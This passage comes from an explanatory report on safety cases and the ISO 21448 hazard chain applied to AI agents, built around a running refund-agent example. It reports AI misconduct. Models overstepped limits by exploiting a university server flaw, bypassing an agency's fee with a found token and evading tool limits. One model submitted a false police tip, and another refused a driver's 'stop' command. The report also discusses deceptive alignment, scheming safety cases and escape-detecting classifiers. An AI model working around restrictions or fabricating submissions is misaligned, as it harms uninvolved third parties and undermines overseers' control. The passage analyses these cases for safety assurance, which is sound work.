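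The shop that runs the refund agent cannot do this, because it does not train the model. It can only change the instructions, tools and limits around the model. The BIG argument is also less developed for general-purpose models. Its template for them largely redraws the categories from Clymer and colleagues, and the York group says research on such arguments is in its early stages.

The refund agent illustrates the difference between a model case and a product case. If the model's developer proved that the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, the shop would still not know how often the agent will refund the wrong lamp. It would be more useful for the shop to know how often the model misreads a document, how readily it follows instructions that a customer has written into an email, and whether the developer will announce changes to it. Even with this information, the shop would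 have to test the whole agent on its own customers' emails.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, using a hypothetical robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, which the customers could build into their own safety cases. They wrote that, as of August 2026, the developers of the most capable models did not provide these.

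A safety case for a model also depends on context. Habli and colleagues discuss a capability that Google DeepMind has used as an example, "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". This capability leads to harm only if a non-expert wants to cause harm and can obtain the materials. A developer who claims that a model lacks dangerous capabilities is therefore making assumptions about the people and safeguards around it, and the claim is harder to check if those assumptions are unstated.

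The general assistant falls between the two. It is a product with a known set of tools, but its users and tasks are nearly as varied as those of the underlying model.

### Reusable templates and a case for evaluating tenders

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates intended for AI products as well as models. The team, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims, arguments and evidence it found. It also wrote four patterns for recurring problems: hazards that come to light only through testing, tasks with no known right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions that involve several numerical thresholds.

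The team applied the pattern for tasks with no known right answer to a government pilot. Normally, two officials score each supplier's bid independently, then settle differences by discussion or with a third person's help. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one official. It received the bid and the scoring rules. The developers deliberately did not train it on past decisions, because training on them would have inflated its agreement with the officials.

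Because the correct scores were unknown, Lee and colleagues claimed only that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. In a test on 200 synthetic bids, the rate of inconsistency was 3.0 per cent for pairs of humans and 2.8 per cent for pairs of a human and the model. The new process also met the team's limit of 5 per cent, and they concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

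The evidence does not support such a broad conclusion. A difference of 0.2 percentage points over 200 bids is less than half a bid. The claim covers safety and fairness, but the case study reports only inconsistency, and two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. The limit is also unclear, because the template applies it to the difference between the two processes, while the case study applies it to the inconsistency rate itself. If it applied to the difference, a process with 7.9 per cent inconsistency would also pass.

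The template did make these problems easy to find, because a reader can see which parts of the claim have no evidence. A certifier could ask the shop for the same format. The shop's claim that the agent decides as well as staff raises the same difficulty about right answers.

### The steps that Feakins and colleagues find missing

The tender case does not list what could go wrong, such as suppliers learning which phrases the model rewards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue more broadly that AI researchers justify safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models by their record in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, but have adopted little of the risk management behind that record. The record supports using safety cases for AI only if those methods are adopted too.

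The table sets out the steps that they find missing, underdeveloped or only implicit, with invented examples for the refund agent.

| Step | What it involves | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Describing the system and its setting, then listing the events that could cause harm | Two members of a household complain about the same lamp, and the agent pays both |
| Risk reduction | Removing the hazard if possible, and otherwise making it less likely or less severe | The shop adds a check for earlier refunds on the same order |
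| Ownership of residual risk | A named person or organisation decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it | The head of payments accepts that the check will miss some duplicate orders |
| Hazard log | A running record of the hazards and the action taken on each | The shop records the duplicate payment, the new check and any later failures |
| Through-life evidence | Evidence from development, release and operation, up to the system's withdrawal | The shop keeps its design decisions, test results and complaints together and updates the case from them |

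Feakins and colleagues put most weight on through-life evidence. They observe that Clymer and colleagues focus on the decision to deploy, and that much later work also argues that a finished model is safe because testing revealed no problems. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and that the absence of crashes in tests is only one part of the argument.

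They also find it unclear which hazards a safety case for a general-purpose model should cover. Pursuit of a badly specified goal is a recognised hazard, but if a safety case covers only catastrophes, they ask whether this hazard counts only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. Developers also have no established industry standards from which to derive detailed safety requirements, as carmakers can from ISO 26262.

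Their own case study starts from the goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It examines deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each of these hazardous events, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each control.

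A separate example shows how they would treat residual risk. A model can learn about dangerous weapons from its initial training data, which is too large to filter completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this is imperfect, the developer adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules before answering. The risk owner must then decide whether to accept the remaining risks, including that human feedback can, as a side effect, make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

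The case study improves the structure of the argument more than the evidence for it. It concerns an unspecified frontier system and relies on published research on possible controls rather than results from one product. It shows where evidence gathered during development would fit in the argument, but not whether a developer could gather enough.

Anthropic's experience with its model Claude Mythos Preview supports the demand for evidence from operation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of the model as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored use.

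Most companies that deploy agents would find the development evidence harder to supply. The shop can document its own decisions about the refund agent, but another company made the decisions that shaped the model. A carmaker can often demand such records from a supplier as a condition of purchase, whereas a small shop has little power over an AI developer.

### What AI developers have published

As of late 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a safety case that covers all the important hazards of a described system in a described environment. The closest is probably Google DeepMind's 2025 case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which covers a single hazard. In it, Google DeepMind claims that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

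The argument has two branches, and the claim follows if both are true. The first is that a model would need two abilities to cause such harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, meaning a working grasp of its own circumstances. The second, based on test results, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

Barrett also led an outside review of this case, published as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The reviewers praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. The case did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether the system was the language model alone or included its tools, memory and safeguards. The stated environment was "internal deployment", which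 could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

The reviewers then looked for cases of severe harm that did not require exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over 460 million dollars. In both incidents, an ordinary mistake reached a privileged system and the usual controls failed to stop it. These examples weaken the first branch of DeepMind's argument.

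The tests also provided weaker evidence than the safety case needed. The reviewers judged them moderate evidence that the model lacked the two abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. The evidence would be weaker still if the model recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently.

The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital examples are the most useful part of the review for software agents, because they suggest that an agent's access can matter more than its ability to deceive. The refund agent has direct access to the shop's money, and its daily limit protects the shop from mistakes as well as from a deceptive model.

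Anthropic publishes a different kind of document, and in February 2026 it issued the first Risk Report under the third version of its safety policy, which assesses several kinds of catastrophic risk from its AI systems. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) followed in April and assesses whether Claude Mythos Preview poses a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to later serious harm. Anthropic examines six main pathways, including poisoning the training data of future models and planting hidden weaknesses in code. The company withholds some text from its public reports but says that an internal stress-testing team and some outside reviewers can see it.

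These reports go further than UL 4600 in disclosure, since UL 4600 does not require a maker to show its safety case to any outsider. But they cover only a few catastrophic risks across the company's models and uses, so a business could not use one as a safety case for an agent that books travel or pays refunds.

### Looking only for confirming evidence

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has objected that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A well-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 despite having a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years.

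Leveson's remedy is to have someone try to show that the system is unsafe. The reviewers of DeepMind's case did this in three counter-cases. They argued that the tests could not support the claim, that the case relied too heavily on human oversight, and that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation and its processes.

Clymer and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2024, recommending that evaluators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, in effect putting the AI system on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who devised risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This history is a reason for caution, but it does not show that using the two together fails. The counter-cases against DeepMind's argument worked as a supplement and exposed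 problems it had left open.

Another reply is to record doubts inside the safety case. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby propose that a finished case should list its answered "defeaters", the reasons a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. This makes a known weakness harder to ignore, but whoever writes the case still chooses which doubts to list and how thoroughly to answer them. DeepMind listed several defeaters, and the reviewers complained that it neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

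UL 4600's prompts and independent assessor partly answer Leveson's objection. The prompts make an author address topics that would be convenient to leave out, and an assessor who checks for completeness would probably have sent back DeepMind's safety case because it lacked definitions. But the CrowdStrike example came from people who were trying to refute a premise, and UL 4600 does not necessarily give anyone that task, since its assessor is mainly an auditor.

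A certifier of agents could require a written counter-case from someone outside the company. One round of reviewing DeepMind's case took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. A review that long would probably cost more than the shop's limit of $24,000 a year on the refund agent's losses. But the agent's case is much smaller, and one sceptical outsider might do useful work on it in a few days.

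### Paperwork and understanding

A safety case can also become a document that a company writes to satisfy a rule and then ignores. Haddon-Cave also criticised the Nimrod case for this, and Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety". There is little firm evidence that safety cases reduce accidents even when companies take them seriously. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that they work. Buhl and colleagues say that most practitioners consider them effective, but practitioners who have spent years writing safety cases may be biased in their favour.

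Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases, because safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so the criticism applies only to safety cases done badly. That is a fair defence of the method, but it does not show that a company under pressure to release a product will follow it. Risk reports can at least include awkward facts. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several process failures covered in Anthropic's August report, including one in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Someone writing to defend a claim of safety has less reason to mention such a failure.

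UL 4600's long lists of prompts could make the paperwork problem worse, since a company can simply write a sentence under each one. The assessor can check that every answer leads to evidence, which should catch unsupported answers but may miss those written without much thought. Safety performance indicators offer more protection, because a measurement that contradicts a claim gives the company a definite reason to reopen the safety case.

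Automation could help keep the document up to date. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes attaching a machine-readable record to each component, such as a model or dataset, that states a safety property and how and under what conditions it was measured. Software would combine these records as developers assemble the system and block any release that violates a set policy. This could stop the shop from switching its refund agent to a new model before rerunning the tests on past requests, but it would not show whether those were the right tests.

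A good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system. In their August 2026 paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues warn that this may no longer hold when AI tools can produce a coherent case and companies are in a hurry. They propose that the person who makes the decision should write a separate statement about their own understanding. This person would have to explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what the system will do, challenge the argument and revise it when the facts change. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The researchers designed tests of these abilities but had not yet tried them on anyone.

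The shop could apply the idea with little effort. Before accepting the residual risk, the head of payments might have to predict how the refund agent will handle a dozen unusual emails and then compare the predictions with what it does.

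## Functional insufficiency: harm from a system that has not broken down

A safety case needs a list of hazards, and listing only the things that can break would leave out most of what can go wrong with an agent. When the refund agent refunds a customer for a lamp that the shop has already replaced, every server may be running and all the code may be working as specified. ISO 21448 gives engineers a vocabulary and a procedure for finding hazards like this.

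### Faults, gaps and limits

ISO 26262 covers faults, which make a system deviate from its intended functionality. A functional insufficiency can cause harm without a fault, and ISO recognises two kinds of insufficiency.

An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some circumstance activates it. ISO's example is adaptive cruise control, which maintains a car's distance from the one in front. If engineers have specified that distance incompletely, the car can follow too closely while meeting every written requirement. Specifications include requirements that engineers derive from later analyses or from assumptions about other components. For the refund agent, they would include the shop's refund policy and the model's instructions.

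A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the same way. ISO mentions limited sensor range, limited computing performance and limited actuation (what the brakes or steering can physically do). Both definitions also cover gaps and limits that leave a system unable to prevent or cope with certain foreseeable misuse.

A limit counts as a functional insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. Every camera has a maximum range, for example, and ISO calls that range a "potential" functional insufficiency until engineers establish that it can contribute in this way.

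The line between faults and insufficiencies is partly a convention. ISO concedes that insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, which are errors in design rather than random breakdowns, but it separates the two because they call for different measures. Engineers can repair a fault by restoring the intended design, but to deal with an insufficiency they have to change the design, restrict the system's use or accept the risk.

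The refund agent could pay the wrong customer for any of these reasons. If a programming error makes the database return the wrong order, the cause is a fault. If the database returns the right order and the model misreads it, the cause is a performance insufficiency. If the refund policy doesn't mention replaced goods and the agent refunds one, the cause is an insufficiency of specification.

### From insufficiency to harm

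The emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle illustrates the whole causal chain. The insufficiency is the system's limited accuracy in telling signs from vehicles. It may have no effect for thousands of miles, until a specific circumstance, called a triggering condition, leads to a mistake. This might be a large sign just beyond a bend, seen against a low sun. The perception software reports a vehicle that is not there, which ISO calls an output insufficiency because it occurs in one component. The car then brakes hard on an open highway, which is the hazardous behaviour of the vehicle as a whole.

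Hard braking injures nobody by itself, but it creates a hazardous event when another car is following closely. Harm follows if the driver behind cannot stop or swerve in time. ISO treats the hazard created by the car's own behaviour as the source of that harm, and the traffic and the failure to regain control as contributing factors.

Conditions can therefore contribute to the mistake, to the harm that follows, or to both. The low sun helps cause the mistake but has little effect on how bad a collision would be. A wet road gives the following driver less chance of stopping but does not affect how the camera classifies the sign. Fog might do both. An engineer who separates the two roles can see more places to intervene. For example, making the car brake less sharply when its sensors disagree would reduce the harm without improving its perception.

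ISO calls an insufficiency "single-point" if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour and "multiple-point" if it does so only when combined with insufficiencies in other components. For example, if the car brakes only when the camera and the radar both report a vehicle, a camera that mistakes a sign for a vehicle can no longer cause the braking by itself.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the maker knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, together with the actions and events that connect them.

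For the braking system, an ordinary car slowing down ahead is a known scenario that testing has shown not to be hazardous. The sign beyond the bend becomes a known hazard once an engineer has seen the car brake for it. A lorry carrying a road sign on its open back might be a hazard that nobody has thought of. Many other unexamined scenarios would be harmless, but the maker cannot tell in advance which ones.

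Engineers repeat a series of steps to shrink both hazardous areas. They specify the function, identify its hazards and set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk they will treat as reasonable. They then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could produce each hazard. If the risk is too high, they change the system or restrict its use and return to the specification. They test the known hazardous scenarios to confirm that the changes worked, and search for unknown ones using methods such as long road tests and simulation. Any hazardous scenario they find becomes a known one and goes through the same steps. After release, the maker continues the search by monitoring incidents in the field.

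A fix can also create new hazards, so the changed system has to go through the loop again. If the engineers require the radar to confirm every vehicle before the car brakes, the false alarms may stop, but the car may then fail to brake for a real vehicle that the radar misses.

Nobody can count the unknown hazardous scenarios that remain, so the maker has to argue that they contribute acceptably little risk. The rarer these scenarios are, the more testing it takes to support that argument.

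The refund agent's shop could make progress in much the same way, by reading old complaints, running the agent on past emails and watching for new kinds of mistake. After a year, most incoming emails would probably resemble something the shop had already tested. The general assistant's maker may never reach that point, because users keep bringing new tasks. Websites also change after the maker has tested them, so a scenario that was known and harmless in March may be hazardous in April.

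### The chain in software agents

Most of the chain carries over to agents if a certifier replaces "vehicle level" with the level of the whole agent. Hazardous behaviour is then an action that affects the outside world, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file. A wrong sentence in the model's working notes is only an output insufficiency until it leads to such an action.

Suppose the general assistant is booking a train and reads "03/04" on a British website as 4 March instead of 3 April. The performance insufficiency is that it reads dates unreliably, and the triggering condition is a page that writes the day first without naming the month. The hazardous behaviour is buying a ticket for the wrong day. Whether the user loses money depends on conditions such as whether the ticket is refundable and whether the user checks the confirmation.

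An invented fact can cause harm in the same way. An assistant is filling in an insurance claim that requires a purchase date, but the user's files do not contain one. The assistant enters a plausible date and submits the claim. The required field and the missing date are together the triggering condition. An assistant that left the field empty and asked the user would have caused no loss.

Engineers disagree about the cause of such inventions, which researchers call hallucinations. In their study of language models in cars, Feakins and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether hallucination is a technical problem, an alignment problem or both. Some researchers have theorems about why it happens and how to manage it, while others consider it inherent in how language models work. The dispute matters less when analyzing a single hazard, because whichever explanation is right, the maker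 can block the agent from submitting a form containing any date that does not appear in the user's files.

In the last example, a user tells the assistant to cancel every subscription that has gone unused for three months, and it cancels a home-insurance policy on which the user has made no claim. A human helper would probably have asked first. The instruction omitted an obvious limit, so this looks like an insufficiency of specification, but the user wrote that part of the specification after the developer had finished its analysis. ISO's definition covers incomplete specifications, but its procedure is designed for ones the developer can examine before release.

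ISO also notes that behaviour the developer intended may not match what a driver expects. This mismatch is likely to be common for agents, because requests in ordinary language omit many details.

### One hazard of the refund agent from start to finish

The table follows one hazard through the analysis, using invented figures. The shop sometimes sends a free replacement for a broken item. Its instructions tell the agent to refund items that arrived broken, but they do not mention replacements.

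| Step | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | Insufficiency of specification: the instructions do not require the agent to check whether the shop has already sent a replacement |
| Triggering condition | A customer who has received a replacement writes again and describes the original damage |
| Hazardous behaviour | The agent refunds an item that the shop has already replaced |
| Conditions that lead to loss | The payment is final, and nobody compares refunds with replacements until the end of the month |
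| Loss before any change | 5 wrong payments a month, averaging 60 dollars: 300 dollars a month |
| Countermeasure | Ordinary code looks for a replacement on the order and, if it finds one, blocks the payment and passes the email to staff |
| Check | The shop reruns a year of past emails about replaced items and confirms that the code blocks each payment |
| Remaining loss | Staff sometimes send a replacement without recording it, leading to about one wrong payment every two months: 30 dollars a month |

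ISO groups countermeasures into changes to the system, restrictions on its function, handovers of authority, and measures against misuse. The shop's solution uses the first three, since it adds a check, stops the agent from paying in some cases, and gives those cases to a person. Adding a sentence to the agent's instructions instead would have closed the gap in the specification, but the shop would still have depended on the model to read the order history correctly, and any inability to do so would be a performance insufficiency.

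The countermeasure also delays some valid refunds, which the row would not show if the shop looked only at wrong payments. Suppose 20 customers a month write about an order with a replacement, and 3 of them have received a second broken lamp. Those 3 are owed refunds, but they will now have to wait for a member of staff instead of getting their money at once. The shop should enter that delay as a new hazard and decide whether it is acceptable, especially since its safety case includes a limit on customers' losses from wrong refusals.

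### Errors that accumulate

ISO 21448's causal model gives little detail on how one component's mistake becomes dangerous behaviour. It has no concept for a sequence of errors over time, although the sequence often decides the outcome in driving. If an object detector misses a stopped lorry in one camera image, the car may react a moment late and make up the delay by braking harder. If the detector keeps missing the lorry as the car approaches, braking harder may no longer be enough.

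Engineers can fill this gap by defining dangerous patterns of error as well as individual errors. For a detector, they might limit the total time it can fail to detect an obstacle during an approach, whether in one long lapse or several short ones. They can work backwards from the collision they want to avoid to the patterns of braking that would cause it, and then to the patterns of missed detections that would lead to that braking. The standard recommends examining a system's architecture for insufficiencies but gives no concrete method for doing so and little detail on how to judge a hazard's severity.

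ISO/PAS 8800 has since added a model of how AI errors arise, but it is too soon to tell whether the revision of ISO 21448 will deal with sequences of errors.

Agents need such a concept even more than cars do, though the dangerous patterns differ. A car's camera supplies a new image many times a second, and each one gives the car another chance to notice a lorry it missed. An agent that misreads a date may write it into its plan and rely on it from then on. It then books a train for the wrong day, books a hotel to match, and emails the user's host about the visit. These steps agree with each other, so a consistency check would pass them all. For a task like this, a standard could usefully require the agent to recheck the date on the original web page before any action it cannot undo.

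The refund agent poses a different danger, which is that it may repeat one small error across many emails. A single wrong refund of 60 dollars may be tolerable, but 40 of them in one afternoon probably mean the agent has misunderstood something. A limit on the number of similar refunds in a day could stop the sequence even if no single payment looked suspicious.

### Language models in control of a car

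The same study by Feakins and colleagues, published in June 2026, comes closest to testing these categories directly on a language model. It used Talk2Drive, an open-source system that lets a driver control a car by speaking. Speech-recognition software transcribes the command, a language model interprets it, and the system runs a short program that acts on the vehicle. The researchers tried four models in a test environment rather than on the road, giving each 30 spoken commands divided equally among highway, intersection and parking scenarios.

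Delay was the more familiar problem, and they classified it under ISO 21448. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to action, during which a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 50 metres. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.1 seconds and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.7. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which worked through a chain of reasoning before answering, once took 105 seconds, in which the car would travel nearly three kilometres. Such a delay is a clear performance insufficiency because even a correct answer may arrive too late for the car to use.

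The other problem was value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as behaviour that agrees with human values and the intent people expect of the system. At an intersection, the driver said, "Stop here please." GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The researchers classed the refusal as an alignment error. They suggest that a tendency to refuse, which developers may have encouraged to keep a chatbot from giving harmful answers, conflicted with vehicle safety.

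The same refusal also fits ISO 21448's chain. The spoken command is the trigger, the car fails to stop, and a collision may follow. In their safety argument, Feakins and colleagues list delay and misalignment as two causes of one hazardous event, delayed steering. The division between the standards therefore mainly concerns where an engineer looks for remedies.

Those remedies are not well developed for alignment. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the subject in only a few short sections, with suggestions that include adversarial testing, stating the desired values and adjusting training rewards. Like the shop that uses the refund agent, a carmaker that uses another company's model can seldom retrain it, so it will mostly state the values in written instructions. Some safety researchers have criticized this approach for trusting the model to police itself.

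One result illustrates a multiple-point insufficiency. The driver said, "Slow down and move to the right lane." In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, the speech software produced an empty transcript, but the system still ordered a change to the left lane. Neither component's weakness alone would have produced that order. With a working transcript, the model would have had a command to follow, and if the model had done nothing when it received no words, the car would have stayed in its lane.

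The researchers also compared each model's choices with those of a simple keyword rule, and the models agreed with it on 17 to 21 of the 30 commands. Agreement does not measure correct driving, since the rule responded to "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left, and all four models did the same. Feakins and colleagues present their results as proof that such failures can occur, not as an estimate of how often they do. Models released since then may respond faster, but faster responses alone would not prevent a refusal to stop.

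### The false police tip

Real incidents are a harder test of the categories because nobody designed them to fit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four types of action by its Claude models on real websites and servers. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

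In the best-known case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, destructive submissions and entering personal data, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

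The SOTIF chain describes this case well. The instructions had a gap, a random choice of page supplied the triggering condition, and the hazardous behaviour was submitting a false statement to the police. The model also seems to have failed to distinguish a made-up tip about a murder from made-up text in a search box, which would be a performance insufficiency. An analyst can cite both this and the gap in the instructions.

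The chain then stopped before much harm occurred, because the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter was outside Anthropic's system, and Anthropic could not have relied on it in a safety case. A more convincing message might have passed through the filter.

The gap is harder to close than to find. A ban on submitting any form would probably also stop the model from using a site's search box, and a ban on "sensitive" forms would again leave the model to judge which forms are sensitive. Fortune also mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. If its instructions told it to stop there, better instructions are unlikely to solve the problem on their own.

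### When a model works around a restriction

Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". According to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos Preview needed a scientific tool hosted by a university and could not reach it. The model found a script on the university's server that would return any requested file. It used the script to obtain the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. A state agency charged a fee for querying its database, and the model avoided the fee by using a token it had found through the agency's public dashboard.

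Calling either case a gap in the specification does little to explain why the model acted as it did or to predict what it will do when it meets the next obstacle. Perhaps nobody had told the model to leave the university's server alone, but after any bad action, someone can write the instruction that would have forbidden it.

A limit of ability fits even less well. ISO's examples are all shortfalls, such as a sensor with too short a range, and the natural remedy is a better sensor. Here a less able model would probably have failed to find the flaw and given up, so more ability could make the behaviour worse. The analyst could say instead that the model could not recognise what it was allowed to do. That may be true in some cases, but the analyst would need evidence for it, because a model that works around a barrier may have recognised the restriction.

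The remaining possibility is that the model interpreted the restriction correctly but gave more weight to finishing the task. ISO 21448 can cover this on paper because training is part of how a developer builds the model. If the training rewarded finished tasks too strongly, the developer's specification for it was insufficient. But this reading puts an agent that never received a limit in the same category as one that interpreted the limit correctly and violated it anyway, and a certifier should treat those agents very differently. The second kind belongs under value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800, and a standard for agents would do well to make it a separate category.

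A certifier could try to tell the explanations apart by experiment. It could repeat the task with an explicit prohibition. If the behaviour stops, that would point to a gap in the specification. It could also ask the model, in a separate session, whether the action is permitted. A wrong answer would suggest a limit of ability. If the model answers correctly but still works around the explicit prohibition, neither category explains the result. These tests are not conclusive, because a model may judge an action correctly when asked about it but overlook the same point halfway through a long task, and it may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

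In these incidents, the security threat also came from the system itself, whereas the cybersecurity standard for vehicles is meant to protect them from outsiders. The agent was the intruder on the university's server, and the victim had no connection with the task. ISO's table of causes does not include this kind of intrusion.

Ordinary faults can also contribute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that models had used configuration errors in the company's sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it tests them, though without compromising any outside system. A misconfigured sandbox is a fault in the traditional sense, but the model's readiness to exploit it is a separate problem that remains after the configuration is fixed.

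Anthropic's response resembles the countermeasures in ISO 21448. The company is changing how it trains its models, which modifies the system, and it has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations, which restricts the function. It has also built a classifier that blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person when a model aggressively probes a test environment or tries to escape it. Bot Mutiny reports that the company considers alignment training alone insufficient, at least in the short term.

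The review that found these cases was a search for unknown hazardous scenarios. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the review began in July with records of cybersecurity tests, then covered other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and widened from severe incidents to milder ones. Anthropic did not state how many incidents it had found, how many records it had examined or in what share of runs the behaviour appeared. The report therefore makes some hazardous scenarios known, but a certifier cannot use it to estimate their probability, which a risk assessment also requires.

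The refund agent could show the same persistence on a smaller scale. Code prevents it from paying more than 200 dollars per refund. Suppose a customer is owed 300 dollars for a broken lamp, the payment fails, and the agent sends two payments of 150 dollars instead of passing the request to staff. If the instructions mention only a limit per refund, the specification has a gap. If they say "never more than 200 dollars per order" and the agent can repeat that rule correctly when asked, the shop has a more serious problem, because the agent may work around other rules too. In either case, the shop can stop split payments by having the code apply the limit to the total paid on each order. It would still have to look for other restrictions that exist only in the agent's instructions.

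## The operating environment: defining where an agent may work

ISO 21448 allows a maker to address a functional insufficiency by restricting the system's use. If the refund agent reads French badly, for example, the shop can keep French emails away from it. To do this for every known weakness, the maker needs a written description of the conditions in which the system may work. For vehicles, this description is called the operational design domain (ODD).

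The British Standards Institution (BSI) glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) also uses SAE International's definition of the ODD as the conditions under which a system is designed to function. According to its notes, these conditions can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

### How engineers write down a vehicle's domain

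*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British specification known as PAS 1883, divides operating conditions into three categories. Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as roads, junctions, tunnels and signs. Environmental conditions include weather, smoke, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the things that move, including other traffic, pedestrians, animals and the vehicle itself, whose speed is part of its ODD.

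The specification includes the ODD for a trial of automated vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The vehicles could use space shared with pedestrians but no public roads. They could run in winds of up to 15 metres per second, rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, and light or moderate snow. They could drive on wet or cracked surfaces, but not on surfaces with ice or potholes.

An ODD can be a checklist or a set of sentences beginning "we allow" and "we do not allow". Sentences make it easier to express conditions that depend on each other. One example in the specification allows motorways except in rain.

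BSI withdrew PAS 1883 in March 2025. ISO had already published an international standard with the same three categories, ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023). This standard requires an objective measurement for every attribute in an ODD. It also separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the vehicle will be deployed, and from the current operational domain, the conditions around the vehicle at this moment. The target domain is often wider than the ODD. For the refund agent, the target domain is whatever customers send to the mailbox, including emails in French.

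Engineers can work out the entries from the hazards. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, did this for a car that parks itself. They traced the danger of hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object back to measurable conditions such as fog, light, road surface and speed, then used simulations to learn more exact boundaries. Two of their published rules conflict. In the same light and fog, one excludes all speeds above about 44 kilometres an hour, while the other allows speeds above about 57 if there is little rain. An engineer would have to resolve this before a car could use the rules.

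### What the domain does in a safety argument

The ODD limits how much the maker has to prove. Because the Olympic Park vehicles were restricted to the park, their maker did not have to analyse the hazards of joining a motorway or test how the vehicles would do it. Without that restriction, the maker would have needed evidence about every kind of road to make the same claim of safety.

ISO 34503 calls for tests inside the operational design domain (ODD), across its boundary and outside it. Outside the ODD, for example, the system should refuse to start. UL 4600 also requires the maker to justify each exclusion from the ODD.

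A broad entry also commits the maker to more than it may intend. Under ISO 34503, a named zone includes everything inside it that the maker does not explicitly exclude. If the general assistant's maker listed "the web" as a zone, the ODD would include fraudulent shops, pages in languages the assistant reads poorly, and sites that do not exist yet. The maker would have to argue that the assistant is acceptably safe on all of them.

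### Khlaaf's categories for AI systems

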